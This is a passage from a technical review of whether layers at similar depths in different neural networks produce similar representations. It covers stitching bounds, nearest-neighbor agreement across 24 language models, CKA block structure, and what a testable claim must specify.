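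Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove that the inference works in the other direction. Let $R_{\text{receiver}}$ be the intact receiver's average squared error on its task, and $R_{\text{stitched}}$ the lowest error that any linear connector achieves. Let E be the average squared error that remains when the best linear map predicts the receiver's activations from the sender's. If the receiver's later layers can enlarge a difference between activations by a factor of at most κ, their bound is equivalent to

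$$\sqrt{R_{\text{stitched}}} \le \sqrt{R_{\text{receiver}}} + \kappa \sqrt{E}$$

For example, if the receiver error is 0.04, the matching error is 0.01 and κ = 1, the stitched network's error is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. A close linear match therefore guarantees a good stitch, but the guarantee is weak if κ is large, as it can be when many layers follow the join. Insulla and colleagues add that a good stitch doesn't guarantee a close match.

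The skeptic can reply that, in that case, the early results from stitching at matching layers don't show similarity either. That is right, but it only means that claims about depth need a different kind of evidence.

### How many depths one layer fits

In small ResNets with affine connectors, one layer fits many depths in backward stitches but not in long forward ones, so the claim isn't generally true. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports much narrower limits for two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers fitted linear maps between the models' activations on 4,000 exam questions and tested the maps on 100 others. The maps worked only near the top of the models, and the change was abrupt rather than gradual.

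This test would be unusually hard on shallow layers if the mapped activations went straight to the receiver's output step, which normally takes input only from the last layer. Chen and colleagues also joined language models of the same family near their middles, with moderate losses. Still, the result shows that the ResNet triangle doesn't reliably predict what linear maps can do between language models.

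The skeptic's argument requires only that one layer fit at many depths in some networks. The skeptic could add that Traft's nonlinear connectors make long forward stitches work too, though the connectors themselves may account for much of that success.

Even if stitching did show similarity, and one layer did fit many depths, that layer could still be more similar to one of its partners than to the rest, and CKA can often identify which. The skeptic's best answer is that CKA picks up differences that the receiver doesn't need for its task. Those differences still matter to a researcher who wants to know what each layer computes, though an engineer who just wants a working network can ignore them.

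### Whether each layer needs a closest counterpart

A claim that similarity follows depth can be true without one-to-one matches between layers. It may mean only that layers at similar depths are more alike, on average, than layers at different depths. Several studies of language models support this weaker claim.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) fitted linear maps between two models with different numbers of layers and found that layers at the same relative depth corresponded most closely. It concludes that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

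*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) matched all the layers of two models at once and let each layer divide its match among several layers of the other model. A layer of a shallower model usually matched several consecutive layers of a deeper one. Simpler methods that matched each layer separately did not reveal this order in the same models, so the finding depends partly on requiring all the matches to fit together.

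*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reconstructs each layer of one model from a weighted mix of another model's layers. Much of the weight fell near the same relative depth, but the strongest matches often lay elsewhere, especially around the middle when the two models had different numbers of layers. The correspondence was less clear in pairs that included a Gemma model.

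The skeptic can object that the weaker claim is too easy to satisfy. Two language models start from the same text and end by predicting the next token, and each changes its activations gradually in between. Their early layers would be more like each other than like late layers, even if the two models did quite different things in their middle layers. To be convincing, a study therefore has to show agreement in the middle layers too.

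Even if no layer had a closest counterpart, claims that similarity follows depth would be false, not meaningless. Hernandez and colleagues predicted that each layer would have a single best counterpart. This turned out to be wrong, which is possible only if the prediction was meaningful. The skeptic has a stronger case against claims that don't name a measure of similarity, because a defender can switch to another measure after any unfavorable result.

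### Nearest neighbors in 24 language models

The strongest evidence that similarity follows depth uses no connector. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 language models from five developers, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the same 2,048 web texts and recorded the last token's activations after every layer. For each text, they found the ten other texts whose activations pointed in the most similar directions.

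Two layers agree if they give the same texts the same neighbors. Let D be the set of texts, and let $N_k(x, f)$ be the k nearest neighbors of text x according to layer f. The agreement between layers f and g is

$$M_k(f, g) = \frac{1}{k\,|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left| N_k(x, f) \cap N_k(x, g) \right|$$

This is the average share of neighbors that the layers have in common. Choosing ten neighbors at random from 2,047 other texts would give about 0.005.

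An invented example has four texts and k = 1. Texts A and B end with a link to Twitter, and C and D end with a date. A and C are about football, while B and D are recipes. The table gives each text's nearest neighbor in three layers.

| Text | Model 1, early layer | Model 2, early layer | Model 2, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (football, link) | B | B | C |
| B (recipe, link) | A | A | D |
| C (football, date) | D | D | A |
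| D (recipe, date) | C | B | B |

The two early layers mostly group the texts by their endings. They agree on A, B and C but not on D, so their score is 3/4. The late layer groups texts by subject and agrees with model 1's early layer on none of them, so that score is 0. Random choices would give 1/3.

A real article about ice climbing gave a similar result. Layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of the article's ten neighbors, many of which ended by inviting readers to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. The depths match only roughly, since layer 10 is 31% of the way through Llama and layer 20 is 48% of the way through Gemma.

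Wolfram and Schein scored every layer of each model against every layer of every other model. In all 276 pairs of models, average agreement was higher near the diagonal of the resulting table than elsewhere.

An ordinary t-test would exaggerate the strength of this evidence, because neighboring layers resemble each other and so their scores aren't independent. The researchers instead made 100,000 scrambled versions of each table by rearranging randomly chosen 5 by 5 blocks, which keeps the resemblance between neighboring layers but breaks up the diagonal. The p-value is the share of scrambled tables with at least as large a difference as the real one. The largest p-value for any pair of models was 0.00484, or 0.0154 with 10 by 10 blocks. The claim is that *every* pair shows the pattern, so its p-value is the largest of the 276, and testing many pairs doesn't raise the risk of a false positive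 as it usually would.

The test is looser for models of different lengths. If the longer model has n layers and the shorter has m, layer i of the longer counts as near layer j of the shorter when

$$j \le i \le j + n - m$$

For two 32-layer models, only the 32 exact matches out of 1,024 layer pairs count as near. For Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, and Mistral 7B, with 32, 1,568 of 2,560 pairs do, or 61%. Layer 16 of the Mistral model counts as near every layer from 16 to 64 of the Llama model. A significant result for models with such different depths mainly shows that one model's early layers don't resemble the other's late ones.

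In a separate, more precise analysis, Wolfram and Schein found that each layer's closest match in another model was never far from the same relative depth. Middle layers also matched about as well as early and late ones. This counts against the skeptic's suggestion that only the shared start and finish make the models look alike.

### What the agreement depends on

The diagonal pattern depends on the texts. It disappeared when Wolfram and Schein used 2,048 random strings of letters, numbers and punctuation. Early and late layers of different models were similar to one another, while middle layers were not. The early and late layers mostly grouped strings by their last few characters.

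Giving English passages to one model and their German translations to another produced only a weak diagonal. Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version were similar at every depth on web texts, but their late layers were much less similar on prompts designed to test instruction following.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the effect of depth varies with the input. At the first layer, models agreed nearly as well on scrambled sentences as on intact ones, but agreement on scrambled sentences fell in deeper layers. Paraphrases moved closer to the original sentences with depth.

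Relative depth also poorly predicts which layers match in some models of very different sizes. The early layers of Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B match almost one to one by layer number, even though layer 15 is 19% of the way through the Llama model and 47% of the way through the Mistral model. Many of the Llama model's middle layers then correspond to only a few Mistral layers, and the late layers resemble one another too closely to show a clear diagonal in the similarity matrix. The models go through similar stages in the same order, but not at a constant relative rate.

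"Similarity follows depth" can also mean that networks become more or less alike toward their final layers. The evidence for this conflicts. Wolfram and Schein found little change with depth. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which reviews this literature, cites a 2020 study in which lower layers were generally more similar across architectures than higher ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) found the reverse in 23 language models. It compared models from different families in a space derived from Jacobians, which are tables of how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. Similarity, measured with a version of CKA, rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 between 60% and 87% of the way through the network. Nearest-neighbor agreement also rose with depth, both in that space and in ordinary activations.

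The best match between layers will also score fairly high by chance, because two deep models can have thousands of layer pairs and each score is noisy. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects for this by shuffling how inputs are paired between the models, using the same shuffle for every layer, and finding the best layer pair again. Repeating this shows how high the best score would be if the models had nothing in common.

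*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses a similar correction and finds that chance scores also rise when layers are wide relative to the number of inputs. It concludes that different networks converge on shared local neighborhoods, which nearest-neighbor agreement measures. Wolfram and Schein's main test is less affected by the problem because it compares averages rather than best matches.

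### Networks in which depth blurs

Layers at different depths can sometimes look nearly identical even under a good measure of similarity. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) compared ResNets of many widths and depths. In very wide or very deep ones, CKA was close to 1 across a long run of consecutive layers, mostly in the last two stages. They call this a block structure, though it is unrelated to residual blocks and also appears in networks without residual connections.

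The layers in such a run share one dominant pattern of variation across the images. CKA can be written in terms of these patterns, known as principal components:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i^X \lambda_j^Y \, \langle u_i^X, u_j^Y \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i^X)^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

Here each u is a pattern, and its λ is proportional to how much of the layer's variation that pattern accounts for. Suppose two layers each have two patterns, with λ = 9 and λ = 1. CKA is 81/82 (about 0.99) if the layers share only the large pattern, and 1/82 (about 0.01) if they share only the small one. One dominant pattern can therefore make two layers look almost identical or almost unrelated, regardless of the rest of their activations.

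Nguyen and colleagues found that, within a network, the same dominant pattern appears throughout a block of similar layers, and removing it from the activations makes most of the block structure disappear. Networks trained from different starting weights have different dominant patterns, so these blocks look very dissimilar across networks. Layers outside the blocks still match broadly by relative depth, even between wide and deep networks.

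The layers in these runs also seem to contribute relatively little to accuracy. Linear probes improve little from one layer to the next, and deleting residual blocks from the middle stage barely lowers the network's accuracy. The runs appear when a network is large for its training data, and training on fewer images produces them in narrower networks too. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier seen an extreme case in a network eight times its original depth, where more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. CKA can't usefully identify which of those layers corresponds to a given layer in another network.

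Vision transformers pose a different problem, because their layers match those of ResNets in order but not in relative depth. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu et al., 2021) found that the first half of a ResNet resembles roughly the first quarter of a vision transformer, and the second half resembles about the next third. The end of the ResNet therefore matches a point only about 58% of the way through the transformer. The transformer's final third is less similar to any part of the ResNet.

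The transformer reaches similar representations in fewer layers partly because attention can combine information from distant parts of an image in the first layer, while early convolutions cover only small areas. Raghu and colleagues tested this by comparing early ResNet layers with different groups of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) in the transformer's first block. Similarity fell steadily as the heads drew on more distant parts of the image.

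Early and late layers are also more alike within a vision transformer than within a ResNet, largely because of the connections that carry each block's input forward. When Raghu and colleagues trained transformers without these connections in one block, the layers before that block had little in common with those after it. How quickly similarity falls with depth therefore depends partly on the network's design.

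### Similarity and distance within one network

Within a single network, it seems natural to expect similarity to fall as two layers get further apart. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures, turn this expectation into a test. For any layers in the order i ≤ j < k ≤ l, a measure m should satisfy

$$m(R_i, R_l) \le m(R_j, R_k)$$

where $R_i$ is the table of activations at layer i. Layers 2 and 6, for example, should be no more similar than layers 3 and 5.

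The benchmark uses this rule to grade 24 measures, so it assumes that similarity falls with distance and can't be evidence that it does. But the grades show how much the answer depends on the measure. The table gives the correlation between two layers' similarity and their closeness, where 1 means similarity falls steadily with distance and 0 means no such relationship. The image datasets are a 100-class subset of ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

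| Measure | ResNet-18, ImageNet | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | ViT-B/32, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.87 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Eigenspace overlap | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.92 | 1.00 | −0.27 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, similarity measured by CKA is almost unrelated to distance, but similarity measured by eigenspace overlap, which compares the spaces that two layers' activations span, follows distance perfectly. Similarity measured by linear regression, a close relative of direct matching, follows distance perfectly in one set of vision transformers (ViT-B/32) and shows a slight trend in the opposite direction in the other.

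Some of the disagreement may be an artifact, because for the convolutional networks the researchers used only the last six layers and had to shrink or sample the grids to make them comparable, which they describe as suboptimal. Even so, whether similarity falls with distance does not depend on the network alone.

### What a testable claim has to specify

A claim that similarity follows depth needs five details before anyone can check it:

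- the measure, since CKA and eigenspace overlap can disagree about the same network
- the family of connectors, if the measure uses any, since a powerful connector can do much of the work itself
- the direction, since many joins work only from deep to shallow
- the task, since a stitch may need to pass on only the information that determines the answer
- the inputs, since the diagonal that appears with web texts is absent with random strings.

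Measures such as CKA and nearest-neighbor agreement require no connector or task, and they give the same result in both directions. Researchers who claim that similarity follows depth should also state how they count depth and how close two layers have to be. Relative depth is the usual choice, but Insulla and colleagues count backward from the output, and the early layers of Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B match best by layer number.

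Take the vague claim that two trained ResNet-18s are similar at similar depths. A testable version could be:

> Suppose we train two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For every pair of blocks, one from each network, we train a 1x1 affine connector on task loss in each direction and score the pair by the lower of the two relative accuracies on the 10,000 test images. Every block will have a higher average score with blocks at most one position away in the other network than with blocks three or more positions away.

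Balogh and Jelasity's results for a ResNet-18 stitched to itself meet this condition, so it is reasonable to predict that two separately trained networks will meet it too. But if only backward stitches counted, the condition would fail for block 8 in the same data, because that block works equally well wherever it joins.
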